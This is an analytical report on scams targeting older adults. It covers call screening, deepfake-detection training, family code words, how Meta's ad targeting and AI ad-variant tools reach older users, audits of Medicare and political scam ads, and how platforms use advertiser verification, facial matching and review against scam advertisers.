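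Written scams are also hard to recognise. Heiding and Lermen point out that a fraudulent email can match an honest one word for word. Scammers can run their drafts through the AI models that defenders use and revise them until they pass. Heiding and Lermen prefer cryptographic proof of who sent a message, which would expose someone pretending to be Medicare but not a fraudster using the name of a newly registered company.

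Call-screening software on a phone answers calls from unknown numbers and asks who is calling and why, and the owner then decides whether to pick up. *FEND* reports that phone makers are rolling this out to consumers. If the software runs entirely on the phone, no audio has to go to a company, which would ease the privacy concerns that Barrington and colleagues raise about monitoring calls.

Even simple screening might prevent losses, since most people in the Chicago experiment escaped the fake agent by never speaking to them. It is still unclear how many scams phone assistants stop. These assistants would probably not have protected Ruth, because the chatbot had told her to expect an adviser's call.

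### Training and warnings

Training usually makes people only slightly better at recognising fakes. *As good as chance* reports an average accuracy of 65% in experiments that tried to improve detection by giving people feedback or help from AI, or by exaggerating the flaws in the fakes. In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showing people typical flaws and correcting their answers helped those with exceptional memory for faces as well as those with ordinary memory.

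Some training mostly makes people more suspicious. A short lesson tested in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but participants became worse at recognising real faces. The lesson on scam emails that Alberts and colleagues tested had a similar drawback.

Fake voices seem harder to learn to recognise. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to fake voices but did not make their answers more accurate. Müller and Choong's game showed players the correct answer after every clip. Their accuracy was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% after the fifteenth, and it stopped improving after about twenty rounds. Some of the apparent gain may come from weaker players giving up sooner.

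There is less evidence on how long the effects of training last. Washburn and colleagues cite a study in which more extensive training with faces produced lasting gains, but say researchers still need to test it with older adults. Teaching people to spot particular flaws, such as mismatched earrings, will also stop helping when new generators no longer make those mistakes.

General warnings have done little to help people recognise fakes. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, most participants failed to identify the fake video even after a warning. Telling people that a video might be fake doesn't tell them what to look for. Advice about what to do before sending money is more useful, because it works even if the fake is perfect.

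### Calling back and family code words

LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, asked older people how they would handle a call from a fake relative. They held six focus groups with 37 residents of an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. The participants were between 70 and 94, although the study describes them as 65 and over.

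Many participants said they would contact the relative directly. This works against even a flawless voice clone if the person dials a number they already have rather than one the caller gives them. Some worried they might not reach the relative in time, and a scammer can exploit that by saying the relative's phone is broken or the police have taken it.

Many had also agreed on a code word with their families, and others would ask a question that only a relative could answer. When a caller claimed to be one woman's grandson, she said she had three and asked which one he was, and he hung up. A code word is probably safer than a family question, since scammers can find the names of grandchildren and pets on social media. But people may forget a code word they have never used, especially when they are frightened or their memory is failing.

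Some participants followed their relatives' advice not to answer unknown callers at all, and missed urgent medical messages as a result.

The focus groups recorded what people do or would do, so they can't show how much money these habits save. The participants also lived independently and were willing to spend an hour discussing scams. Code words only protect against someone posing as a relative or friend, and "distress" calls account for a tiny part of older adults' reported losses.

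Calling back works against more kinds of scam, including fake banks and government agencies. Ruth could have found the Social Security Administration's number on an old letter and asked whether the relief card existed. But LaRubbio and colleagues note that people must first become suspicious to make such checks, and Ruth had no doubts about the card. A fixed rule of always making an independent call before sending money to a new recipient would avoid that problem, because the person wouldn't need to notice anything wrong with the voice, the video or the story.

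## How do scam ads find older users?

Anyone who buys an ad on Facebook can target users over 65, and many scammers do. Meta's software shows the ad to the people in that group who seem most likely to respond, and someone who clicks on one scam ad will probably see more. Two audits have traced millions of dollars of scam advertising on Meta's platforms, much of it for fake government benefits. Neither audit shows how much of the older audience is due to the scammers' targeting and how much to Meta's software.

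### What the scammer chooses

The simplest way for scam advertisers to reach older users is to set an age range and a list of places for an ad. The Tech Transparency Project found more than 250 ads from an account called Health Benefits for Seniors. One claimed that President Trump had made Americans eligible for extra money in their Social Security checks. The advertiser aimed it mainly at people aged 65 and over in more than two dozen states, and it reached an estimated audience of over a million.

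Scammers can also reach older people through an ad's wording. Graphika's *Scammers post Meta ads offering free phones and financial aid* describes a campaign that used video, almost certainly AI-generated, to offer free phones to adults "over 60". Because the offer excludes younger people, the scammer could leave the age setting open and still collect mostly older people's details. ISD's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) found more than 20 pages that had spent over $3.1 million advertising permits to carry a concealed gun, mostly a "national" permit that doesn't exist. These ads often targeted older people and veterans, and one featured a grandmother who had supposedly got her permit online. Some used AI-generated images and cloned voices to impersonate police officers and politicians.

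An advertiser can also start from a list of people. To build a "lookalike" audience, an advertiser such as a hearing-aid shop uploads its customers' email addresses or phone numbers. The platform matches these to accounts and looks for other users who resemble the customers. A scammer could upload the contact details of earlier victims, without knowing what those victims have in common. It is unclear how often scammers do this.

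### What the software adds

Delivery optimisation uses each response to adjust who sees an advertisement, within the limits the advertiser sets. If retired women in Florida fill in a scammer's form twice as often as everyone else, they will see the advertisement more often, even if the scammer never thought of targeting them.

This process may steer bad ads towards older people. Even among Facebook ads targeted at all US adults, older users have seen a larger share of problematic ones, including clickbait, than younger users.

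Meta's staff noted in internal documents that users who click on scam advertisements are likely to see more of them, according to Reuters articles republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. The company's personalisation system tries to match advertisements to people's interests, and it uses clicks as a sign of interest. Users can therefore be shown more scams even if the system hasn't identified the advertisements as scams or the users as easy to deceive.

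Suppose the woman of 70 in the earlier auction example clicks on the fake benefits card, and the software then doubles its prediction that she will click on similar offers. Another scammer, who bids only 50 cents, has so far been losing to the hearing-aid shop. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Advertiser | Bid per click | Score before her click | Score after her click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake benefits card | $1.00 | $30 | $60 |
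| Another fake card | $0.50 | $15 | $30 |
| Hearing-aid shop | $2.00 | $20 | $20 |

Both scammers now outrank the shop, including one she has had no contact with. That scammer gains much the same advantage as it would by buying a list of earlier victims. Meta's quality scores and penalty bids could weaken the effect, and Reuters gives no figure for its size. The effect may last longer for older people, whose clicking did not decline during the three-week phishing experiment.

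### Thirty Medicare advertisers

In May 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published *Scambook*, a report on Medicare scams. CCDH is a campaign group that wants platforms to lose legal protection for deceptive advertisements they profit from. According to Knutsson, who writes about consumer technology for Fox News, CCDH's researchers examined more than 90,000 advertisements from Meta's Ad Library, a public database, and identified the 30 Medicare scammers who had spent the most. Those 30 had run 42,984 of the advertisements.

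CCDH counted an advertisement as a scam if it promoted supposed extra benefits to people on Medicare and used deceptive tactics, such as false government branding, invented deadlines or fake endorsements. One ad used a deepfake of Oprah Winfrey to promise a card that would cover food, rent and gas.

This definition depends on what an advertisement claimed, not on what happened to the people who clicked. Some private Medicare plans do offer extra benefits to some members, so the definition could cover exaggerated advertisements for real benefits as well as complete inventions. The Miami Herald's *Medicare Scam Ads Earned Meta Millions on Facebook* reports that, in many cases, people who clicked had to submit personal data or ended up in plans with worse coverage than they already had. CCDH's main figures measure views and revenue, not victims' losses.

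In the year to 11 March 2026, the scammers' advertisements received 215 million impressions, nearly six times as many as in all earlier years on record combined. CCDH estimates that Meta earned $14.3 million from these advertisers, including $12.4 million in that year. The estimate for that year works out at about $58 per thousand impressions, nearly three times the price in the imaginary auction. Honest insurers and brokers presumably push the price up by competing for the same audience.

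People over 65 accounted for 73% of the impressions, or 185 million by CCDH's estimate. People aged 55 to 64 accounted for another 50 million, and everyone younger for only 6% or 7% of the total. Because 185 million is more than 73% of 215 million, the age figures probably cover all years, with a total of about 250 million.

The 73% is weak evidence that Meta's software steers scams towards older people. An honest Medicare advertisement would also have a mostly older audience, because most Americans become eligible for Medicare at 65. The states where the scammers were most active, Texas, Florida, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, also have large Medicare populations. To isolate the software's effect, researchers would need to run similar honest and deceptive advertisements with identical settings and compare who saw them.

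The audit gives better evidence about enforcement. Meta removed some of the ads, but only after they had received 72 million impressions and earned the company an estimated $3.7 million. About three-quarters of the $14.3 million therefore seems to have come from ads that Meta didn't remove. Of 86 ads with identical content, Meta rejected 48 and allowed 38 to run.

Meta told Knutsson that it fights scams aggressively and that scammers are "determined criminals" who use increasingly sophisticated methods. It said it had removed over 159 million scam advertisements in the previous year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Both sides' figures can be right, since a count of removals doesn't measure how many scams got through. An unreported advertisement may also have had thousands of views before it was removed.

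### Sixty-three political advertisers

The Tech Transparency Project's October 2025 audit covered advertisements that Meta classes as political. Meta keeps these in the Ad Library for seven years, with figures for spending and audience. The researchers downloaded lists of the biggest spenders for four periods, ranging from a single day to 90 days and all ending on 1 July 2025. They examined the first 15 pages of each list and classed an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of these conditions:

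- It offered government benefits that journalists or fact checkers had identified as fake.
- It used tactics that the FTC describes as signs of a scam.
- It had multiple complaints from people who told the Better Business Bureau that it had scammed them.
- Its advertisements resembled those of a network that the group and ProPublica had exposed in 2024.
- Meta had removed some of its advertisements for deceptive business practices.

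The researchers found 63 such advertisers, which had run more than 150,600 political ads and spent $49 million over the lifetime of their accounts. Meta had removed ads from all 63 in the previous twelve months, but 30 were still advertising on 30 September 2025.

Because the conditions apply to advertisers rather than individual ads, the $49 million would include spending on any honest ads they ran. The group also interprets "scam" broadly. Some of the advertisers sold "free" hats and cups that signed buyers up for recurring charges, and others promoted a financial newsletter. By the group's figures, these accounts spent at least $6.2 million in the 90-day period, about a third of the $18 million it attributes to scammers. Several others used deepfakes of politicians, including Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but the group doesn't give a total for deepfake spending.

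The audit also misses smaller spenders and any scam outside the political category. Meta doesn't archive ordinary advertisements, and when it catches a scam it often deletes the advertiser's whole page, according to Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* (2025). CCDH's estimates of views and revenue presumably rely on the political archive too. Because the two audits overlap in time and subject, adding their totals would probably count some money twice.

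In both audits, advertisers spent roughly $330 per advertisement. Scammers can spread a large budget over many copies, so they lose little when Meta removes one. An account called Senior Health Daily USA ran 59 identical versions of an advertisement for a Medicare spending card. Meta removed more than three-quarters of them, but the account still spent over $1.3 million in all.

Meta's removal of scam ads from Ad Library search results may make other audits less reliable. Reuters reported in December 2025 that, in Japan, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people used to search for scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted what they found. Meta later added the tactic to a global plan that covered the United States. Researchers who search for those words could therefore find fewer scams than users see. The Tech Transparency Project avoided much of this problem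 by starting from spending lists instead of keywords. Meta denies that the practice is misleading, saying it also removes the ads from its platforms.

Meta declined to comment to the Tech Transparency Project. It told The New York Times that it enforced its rules vigorously and would invest in new technical defences.

### A tool that rewrites the advertisement

Meta's Advantage+ Creative feature also uses AI to generate new versions of an advertisement's text and pictures, tests them on users and moves the budget to the versions that perform best. In May 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, predicted that the company would be able to produce and test about 4,000 versions of an advertisement. For a scammer, the best-performing version may be the one that deceives the most people. If the audience is over 65, the test will find the wording that works best on that age group.

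Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz encountered the tool in November 2025 while testing whether Meta would run an obvious get-rich-quick offer. He made a flimsy website and Facebook pages for "Jeff Horwitz Research", along with ads that showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at a computer. The ads asked viewers if they wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Lawyers checked the ads, and Horwitz limited the text to a question so that it made no false claim. He told resellers whose accounts Meta treats more leniently that he intended to break its rules, then bought the ad space through them.

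Advantage+ suggested ten variants with new pictures, including some of AI-generated people of different ethnicities. One variant included the text "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Horwitz had not mentioned any system, so the software had turned his question into a false promise. This could matter in court because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for content that others supply. Meta's software recommended that he approve all ten variants, but he declined because some of the claims broke Reuters' rules against false statements.

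Horwitz's own versions of the ads began running within 20 minutes. They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. More than three dozen people contacted him, including a man in North Carolina who had been "up all night looking for work". Horwitz told them that he was a reporter and that the returns were too good to be true.

Horwitz had planned to spend about $300, which would be no more than about $8 per inquiry. In the leaked call-centre records, about one in 14 registrants paid a first deposit of $250. At that rate, a scammer would spend less than $120 on advertising for each first deposit, and could then ask for much more. Reaching older Americans might cost more, since he included India and Brazil partly because Meta's tools suggested that users there would be cheaper to reach.

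The test was small, and the special accounts probably helped. In an earlier trial without a special account, Horwitz confirmed that Meta's systems often shut down suspicious advertisements immediately. Because he rejected the AI variants, the test can't show whether Meta would have approved them or whether they would have attracted more people. It also doesn't show how old the respondents were. After Reuters presented its findings, Meta deleted its public directory of advertising partners and said it was reviewing the programme.

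### Google, YouTube, TikTok and X

Scammers don't need an age setting to find older people on a search engine, because someone who searches for Medicare plans is probably close to 65 or helping someone who is. In October, when the annual enrolment period begins, Blankenship (2026) reported in *Searching for Medicare Plans?* an FTC warning that scammers buy advertisements resembling official Medicare websites.

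Researchers have found far more dubious health advertising on Facebook than on Google. In a study published by the Social Science Research Council, they collected 350,549 Facebook ads and 2,073 Google ads for products that supposedly cured or controlled conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. The Facebook ads had a total reach of almost 878 million in the EU, which exceeds its population, so many people must have been counted more than once. The Google ads received between 5.9 and 8.3 million impressions there. Reach and impressions are different measures, and the researchers may have found Facebook's ads easier to collect, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

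Meta's staff also concluded, after reviewing online communities where fraudsters discuss their work in April 2025, that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese advertising business found TikTok "stricter" too, but their research covered only that market.

Scammers can also run the same ad on several platforms. ABC News' *Political ads on social media rife with misinformation and scams* (2024) describes one that appeared on Facebook, YouTube and elsewhere, offering free gifts to Trump supporters who took a quick poll. People gave their card numbers to pay $5 for shipping and later found an $80 charge.

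Much less public evidence exists about scam advertisements on TikTok and X than on Meta's platforms, especially about those that reach older users. This may partly be because Meta is easier to study, since it publishes spending and audience figures for political advertisements. Americans did report losing more money in 2025 to scams that began on Facebook than to scams that began on any other social platform, according to FTC figures cited by CCDH, but those losses include scams that involved no advertisement.

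## Can platforms keep scam advertisers out?

Platforms stop hundreds of millions of scam advertisements a year, but a scammer who loses one account can often get another. Checking every advertiser's identity makes that harder. In Meta's tests, such checks cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the countries that required them, but Meta's software then showed the blocked ads more often to people in other countries.

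### What review systems examine

Programs trained to recognise rule-breaking ads check the text, images and video of every ad on Meta's platforms, according to Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access* (2024).

An ad for a benefits card can look harmless by itself, so it also matters where the ad leads and who is paying for it. Mir's *Google used Gemini to block 8.3 billion ads in 2025* reports how Keerat Sharma, Google's head of ads safety, described the company's system to reporters in 2026. Google's Gemini model analyses the ad together with the landing page (the page that opens when someone clicks), the account's history and the behaviour of the people who manage it. A hearing-aid shop and a scammer might both offer a free hearing test, but the scammer is more likely to have a new website and a new account.

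Payment details can expose a scammer before the first ad runs. Google looks for illegitimate payment information while an advertiser is setting up an account, according to *Our 2024 Ads Safety Report shows how we use AI* (Rodriguez, 2025).

User reports come last, after people have seen the ad. Google says it acted on more than four times as many reports in 2025 as in 2024. According to the Reuters articles republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. They estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these, and hoped to reduce that to 75%. Meta may handle reports about ads better than those about messages. But the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, says Meta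 still doesn't give users adequate tools for reporting scam ads. Meta rejects the findings.

A reviewer can also understand an ad correctly and still let it run, because the rules don't forbid it. In late 2024, Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its rules. The rest, which included ads for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

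### How scammers get past review

Scammers use cloaking to get past the platform's check of the landing page. Their website tries to detect who is visiting, then shows the platform's software a harmless page, such as a recipe blog, and shows a 74-year-old who taps the ad the fake benefits card. A reviewer following up a complaint may also see the recipes. Propellerfish, the consultancy that studied Meta's Chinese advertising business, reported that technology firms in China sell tools for disguising fraudulent ads as innocent ones.

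An account's history doesn't help identify a scammer who has stolen or rented the account from someone honest. The weather forecaster whose hijacked Facebook page ran more than 300 "free cash" ads had presumably built a good record over years. Complaints may not end the abuse quickly either. A Canadian air force recruiter estimated that she and her friends sent Meta more than 100 reports after a hacker took over her account and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scheme. The account stayed up for over a month, and at least five people who knew her lost money. That scam used ordinary posts, but a hijacked account can buy ads too.

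Scammers can also open new accounts after a ban. To buy most ads on Meta's platforms, a customer needs only an account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If nobody checks those details, a banned scammer looks like a new customer. Meta's staff found in 2022 that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta says it routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. It can't reject all new advertisers without also excluding honest businesses that are advertising for the first time.

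Meta protects some accounts from automatic ad removal. It sells most of its advertising in China through 11 large agencies, and when its software flags an ad from one of their accounts, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it. Meta calls this "mistake prevention", presumably because wrongly removing a big customer's ads is expensive. That review can take days or never happen. According to one internal document, the delay gave scammers enough time "to accomplish their objectives".

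The agencies share these accounts with smaller resellers, which is how the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz got his test ads onto Facebook. One of Meta's Chinese partners promises customers an "80% lower chance of suspension". In May 2025, Meta's staff examined 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month and found that more than three-quarters of the spending came from protected accounts. Meta says the figures were not final. A platform could close this gap by pausing flagged ads during review, although some honest advertisers would then lose a few days of sales.

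### Matching famous faces

Meta uses facial recognition against ads that misuse a celebrity's image. When its systems flag an ad as a possible scam showing a public figure whom scammers might exploit, they compare the face with the person's Facebook and Instagram profile pictures. If the face matches, Meta blocks the ad once it has also determined that the ad is a scam. The second check is needed because celebrities also appear in honest ads.

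In testing, Meta's facial recognition system more than doubled the number of celebrity scam ads the company caught. By September 2025, the system covered nearly 500,000 public figures. In the first half of that year, user reports of such ads, relative to all ad views, fell by 22% worldwide.

Meta could double the share of celebrity scam ads it catches and still see only a 22% fall in reports. If it had been catching 20 of every 100 such ads and then caught 40, the number getting through would fall from 80 to 60, or by 25%. The fall in reports is uncertain evidence about facial recognition, since Meta introduced other measures in the same period. Better deepfakes could also reduce reports, because people don't report the ones that fool them.

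Google reports a much larger improvement. It changed its rules in 2024 so that it could suspend advertisers who impersonate public figures, and then suspended more than 700,000 accounts. Reports of these ads fell by 90% that year, according to Rodriguez. Suspending the whole account may work better than removing ads one at a time, but both companies reported their own figures, and neither explains them in enough detail to compare them.

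Singapore's experience suggests that scammers adapt. In September 2025 its police ordered Meta to protect certain senior officials from impersonation on Facebook. Scams impersonating those officials became less common, but scammers switched to people the order didn't cover, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). A second order in January 2026 extended the protection to other officials, to people at high risk of impersonation and, by the end of June, to notable Facebook users in general. Scammers can still impersonate less famous people, though doing so is presumably less useful to them. When a reporter asked whether Google could also detect impersonation of lesser-known people, Sharma answered, "that's a maybe for now".

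Facial matching might have detected the clip of the president that Ruth saw in the hypothetical case, but it would not detect an advertisement in which an unknown, AI-generated pensioner praises the same card.

### What removal totals leave out

Both companies publish large removal totals. The figures below come from Meta (2026) and Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report*:

| 2025 | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|
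| Scam ads removed | 159 million | 602 million |
| Accounts removed or suspended | 10.9 million linked to scam centres | 4 million for scam-related activity |
| Caught early | 92% of scam ads, before anyone reported them | Over 99% of all prohibited ads it caught, before anyone saw them |

The figures in the last row measure different things, because people may have seen an ad that nobody reported. Google's figure is stricter, but it is also a share of only the ads that Google caught. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* leaves out that qualification and says the company's systems caught over 99% of all "policy-violating ads", which nobody can know without also counting the ads that the systems missed. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in total, so the remaining 1% could be as many as 83 million ads that ran before it acted.

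A platform may remove more scam ads because it enforces its rules better or because it has more scammers. Suppose one platform receives 100 scam ads and removes 90, while another receives 1,000 and removes 800. The second removes almost nine times as many but leaves 200 running, compared with 10 on the first. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* (November 2025) took Google's higher removals as some evidence that Meta was doing worse, but also noted that no platform publishes how common scams are.

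A platform could measure the scam ads that remain by having independent reviewers judge a random sample of the ads people saw. Meta's internal estimate of 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day is closer to this because it counts views. In public, the company prefers to cite user reports of scams, which it said had fallen by 50% in the year to December 2025. User reports are more informative than a removal total because they concern ads that got through, but they depend on users recognising a scam and thinking it worth reporting.

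### Taiwan

With advertiser verification, a platform checks who the advertiser is as well as reviewing what the ad contains. The most detailed evidence on its effects comes from Taiwan. A December 2025 Reuters article, republished by Carrier Management, describes what happened there, based on Meta's internal documents.

In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Regulators also told Meta to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. They gave Meta more time when it asked, but its response over the following months didn't satisfy them. In 2024, the regulators extended the verification requirement to all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad.

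Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. In the documents, staff also estimated that ads worth $342 million a year, or 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, broke its rules, which implies annual ad sales there of roughly $1.9 billion. Fines of $180,000 each on about 10,500 ads would equal that revenue. By comparison, the 63 scam advertisers that the Tech Transparency Project identified in the United States ran more than 150,000 ads.

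Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. In 2025 Taiwan fined it about $590,000 for four violations.

In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the places that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says that stricter regulation over the previous year reduced the rate of investment scam ads by 96% and of impersonation ads by 94%.

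These figures differ partly because they cover different ads. Meta's figure is for scam ads in general, while the ministry's covers only two types, which were also the ones regulators cared about most. As a hypothetical example, if those two types made up 30% of all scam ads and fell by 95% while the rest didn't change, the total would fall by 28.5%, almost exactly Meta's figure. Scammers may also have relabelled some of their investment ads as something else.

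The two sides also measured over different periods and attributed the results to different causes. Meta measured the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry covered a whole year in which Taiwan also built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a website where citizens could report fraud, and worked with companies to detect scams. The threat of a $180,000 fine also gave Meta a strong reason to improve its ordinary review. The 29% is therefore the better estimate of the effect of identity checks alone, although "as much as" suggests that some tests found less. The ministry's figures may be closer to what a determined government can achieve with every measure at once. Both sides had an interest in the answer, and neither side's figures measure how much less money people lost.

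### Where the blocked ads went

Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often in the advertiser's other target countries. A March 2025 document says that the revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" and adds, "This would go for harm as well."

Suppose a scammer spends $900 a day, split equally between Taiwan, Canada and the United States. If Taiwan blocks the ads, the software can raise spending to $450 in each of the other two countries. The scammer's ads would disappear from Taiwan, but total spending on them would stay the same. A researcher who used Canada as a comparison would overstate the benefit of the block, because some of Taiwan's scam ads would have moved there.

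When Horwitz tested Meta's system as an advertiser, it would not let him choose Taiwan or Singapore, but it accepted the United States. Older Americans may therefore see some of the ads that verification keeps out of those two places.

Meta's staff concluded that verifying advertisers in only some countries would mostly move scams to the others. That is a good argument for a worldwide rule, but a weaker one against a national rule in the United States. An ad for a fake Medicare card is useless in Canada, so the scammer can't just redirect it there. Scammers could still move to another platform or from paid ads to free posts.

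### What an identity check can't show

Checking advertisers' identities doesn't always keep scammers out. Meta has checked the identity of political advertisers in the US since 2018, yet the 63 scam advertisers in the Tech Transparency Project's audit had all run political ads, and together they spent $49 million. Some may have avoided the check by not declaring their ads as political, but that seems unlikely to explain how these accounts spent so much for so long.

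In an analysis in Taiwan, Meta similarly found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who submitted their details. If that compares total amounts, verified advertisers still produced a third of the problematic advertising.

Scammers can get past verification by renting a verified account or paying to use someone else's name, and Propellerfish found that some use AI to forge documents. Verifying a reseller is an even weaker check on the customers who advertise through it. In 2024, half of the advertising from newly verified Chinese resellers broke Meta's safety rules.

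Verification makes a ban harder to escape, because the scammer needs another identity as well as another email address. Google says its checks have helped stop suspended advertisers from returning, according to Mediaweek's *Google unveils progress and updates in new ad safety report*. The benefit depends on how quickly the platform bans scammers. If a borrowed identity costs $200, that may ruin the scammer's profit when the account lasts a day, but it hardly matters when the account lasts long enough for the scammer to spend $1.3 million on ads, as one in the audit did.

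Platforms could also check whether an advertiser has permission to sell what it advertises. Google requires financial advertisers in some countries to show that the national regulator has authorised them, and in 2026 it extended this requirement across the EU. Google's *Expanding financial advertiser verification across Europe* says the requirement has helped block or remove 327.8 million unauthorised financial ads worldwide. These checks target fake investments, the most expensive type of fraud for older Americans. But they would have missed the scam in Ruth's case, because the ad offered a benefits card and Daniel mentioned the savings scheme only later, by phone.

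Singapore first tried verifying only the advertisers that seemed risky. Reports of scam ads on Facebook rose by 12% between June and December 2024 (Chia, 2025, *Facebook advertisers must verify their identities by end-June*). Meta then agreed to verify all its advertisers there. The police figures include unpaid posts, which the checks didn't cover, so the rise doesn't prove that selective checks failed. On Facebook Marketplace, where individuals sell goods, selective checks on sellers coincided with a fall of about 55% in e-commerce scams. Scams reported on all the online services covered by Singapore's rules fell by about 37% from 2024 to 2025, according to Marketing-Interactive, but the police say several factors influenced the trend.

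### What verification would cost

Meta's staff estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion. They thought blocking those who remained unverified could also reduce the company's revenue by up to 4.8%, which would be about $7.9 billion at its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. A vendor that works with Google quoted at least $20 per advertiser, a price described in one document as too expensive. Meta says it turned the vendor down because the process was too slow, regardless of price.

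The $7.9 billion is an upper limit. Some of the lost revenue would come from honest small businesses that couldn't or wouldn't complete the check, and excluding them would cost both them and Meta money. The rest would come from scammers, whom the policy is meant to keep out. The documents do not show how much would come from each group.

Meta charges businesses up to $349.99 a month for a verified badge and better customer support, and managers also worried that fewer would pay if everyone had to pass a free identity check. Time was less of an obstacle, since Meta could introduce universal verification in any country in under six weeks, according to the documents.

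Meta's spokesman Andy Stone says verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "higher-impact tools". Meta's tests support his first point, since verification removed at most 29% of scam ads. That reduction is still valuable if the other tools don't remove the same ads. Meta staff wrote in November 2024 that "know your customer" policies were "commonly understood to be effective at reducing scam-risks".

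### Promises for 2026

In March 2026 Meta promised that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% at the time. The share was 55% in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026). Meta told The Record that it was not aiming for 100% because it preferred a "risk-based approach", and that the other 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as "local ice cream shops" (*Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*).

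Measuring progress by share of revenue can overstate it, because a few large companies buy much of the advertising. If ten big advertisers paid for 90% of the ads, a platform could reach the target by verifying those ten and ignoring thousands of small ones. At 2024 revenue, the unverified 10% would still be about $16 billion a year. One of Meta's managers has said that real scams might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024, so all of that money could come from unverified advertisers. Much therefore depends on how well Meta can tell real small businesses from scammers posing as them.

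Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all advertisers. In 2025 Google said it had verified more than 90% of them, according to Reuters. Sharma says instead that more than 90% of the ads people see come from verified advertisers, which is a weaker claim for the same reason Meta's is. In Australia the share was 98% in 2025, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*.

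Meta's internal documents give reason to be cautious about its promise. Staff planned to announce universal verification in the first half of 2025, partly to "set our own definitions of verification", but the leadership postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. Meta also planned to delay mandatory checks by offering regulators a voluntary scheme, asking for time to let it work, verifying only "new and risky" advertisers after six months, and seeking an extension if regulators still required full verification. Meta denies that it has tried to stall regulation. A 90% target is much more than a token scheme, but it falls short of the universal verification that, according to the documents, Meta was trying to avoid.

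Meta still sets different rules in different countries. In Thailand, it began extending checks in late 2025 to advertisers who meet its risk criteria (Hyde-Carter, 2025, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*). Singapore has become stricter, requiring Facebook, Instagram and TikTok to check advertisers there against government-issued records by 31 January 2027 and to block ads from unlicensed financial firms, according to Singapore Law Watch.

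In the United States, Meta's 90% target is voluntary. The European Commission published its preliminary findings on 3 December 2026, four weeks before Meta's deadline, and was still asking the company for effective ways to identify who is behind its ads. Stone replied that the Commission had overlooked work that users don't see, and cited the 159 million removals (Markovic, 2026, *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads on Facebook*).

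## What does a platform gain and lose by running scam ads?

Meta's staff estimated in late 2024 that the company earned about $7 billion a year from ads with clear signs of fraud, and they expected fines of no more than $1 billion. On those figures, removing scam ads faster would cost Meta more than it would save in fines. But the $7 billion overstates the cost of removal, because honest advertisers would buy many of the same ad spaces. Scams can also drive away users and customers.

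### Three estimates

The main figures come from internal documents that Reuters described in late 2025, in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes republished. They measure different things:

| Estimate by Meta's staff | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $16 billion, or 10.1% of 2024 revenue | Ads for scams, illegal gambling and all other banned goods and services |
| $7 billion a year | "Higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud |
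| 15 billion a day | Views of those higher-risk scam ads |

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta later found that the true share was lower, because the estimate included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a new figure. In February 2026, Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, said the estimate included suspicious ads that might have been honest, according to Campaign Asia's *Adland faces calls to tackle scam ads*. She said it also included ads from real businesses whose methods scammers copy, such as very large discounts.

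Amin estimated that high-risk scams "might" make up 3% to 4% of revenue, though she said Meta had not validated that number and does not measure it. On 2024 revenue, that would be $4.9 billion to $6.6 billion. The staff's $7 billion estimate is 4.3% of revenue, so Meta's objection to the $16 billion figure barely changes the estimate for scams.

Meta responded to the 15 billion figure only with a general defence. Stone said that the documents "present a selective view", that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025.

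If the $7 billion and the 15 billion daily views cover the same ads, Meta earns about $1.28 per thousand views. The Medicare scammers in CCDH's audit paid about $58 for the same number, so most scam ads probably cost much less than those aimed at older Americans.

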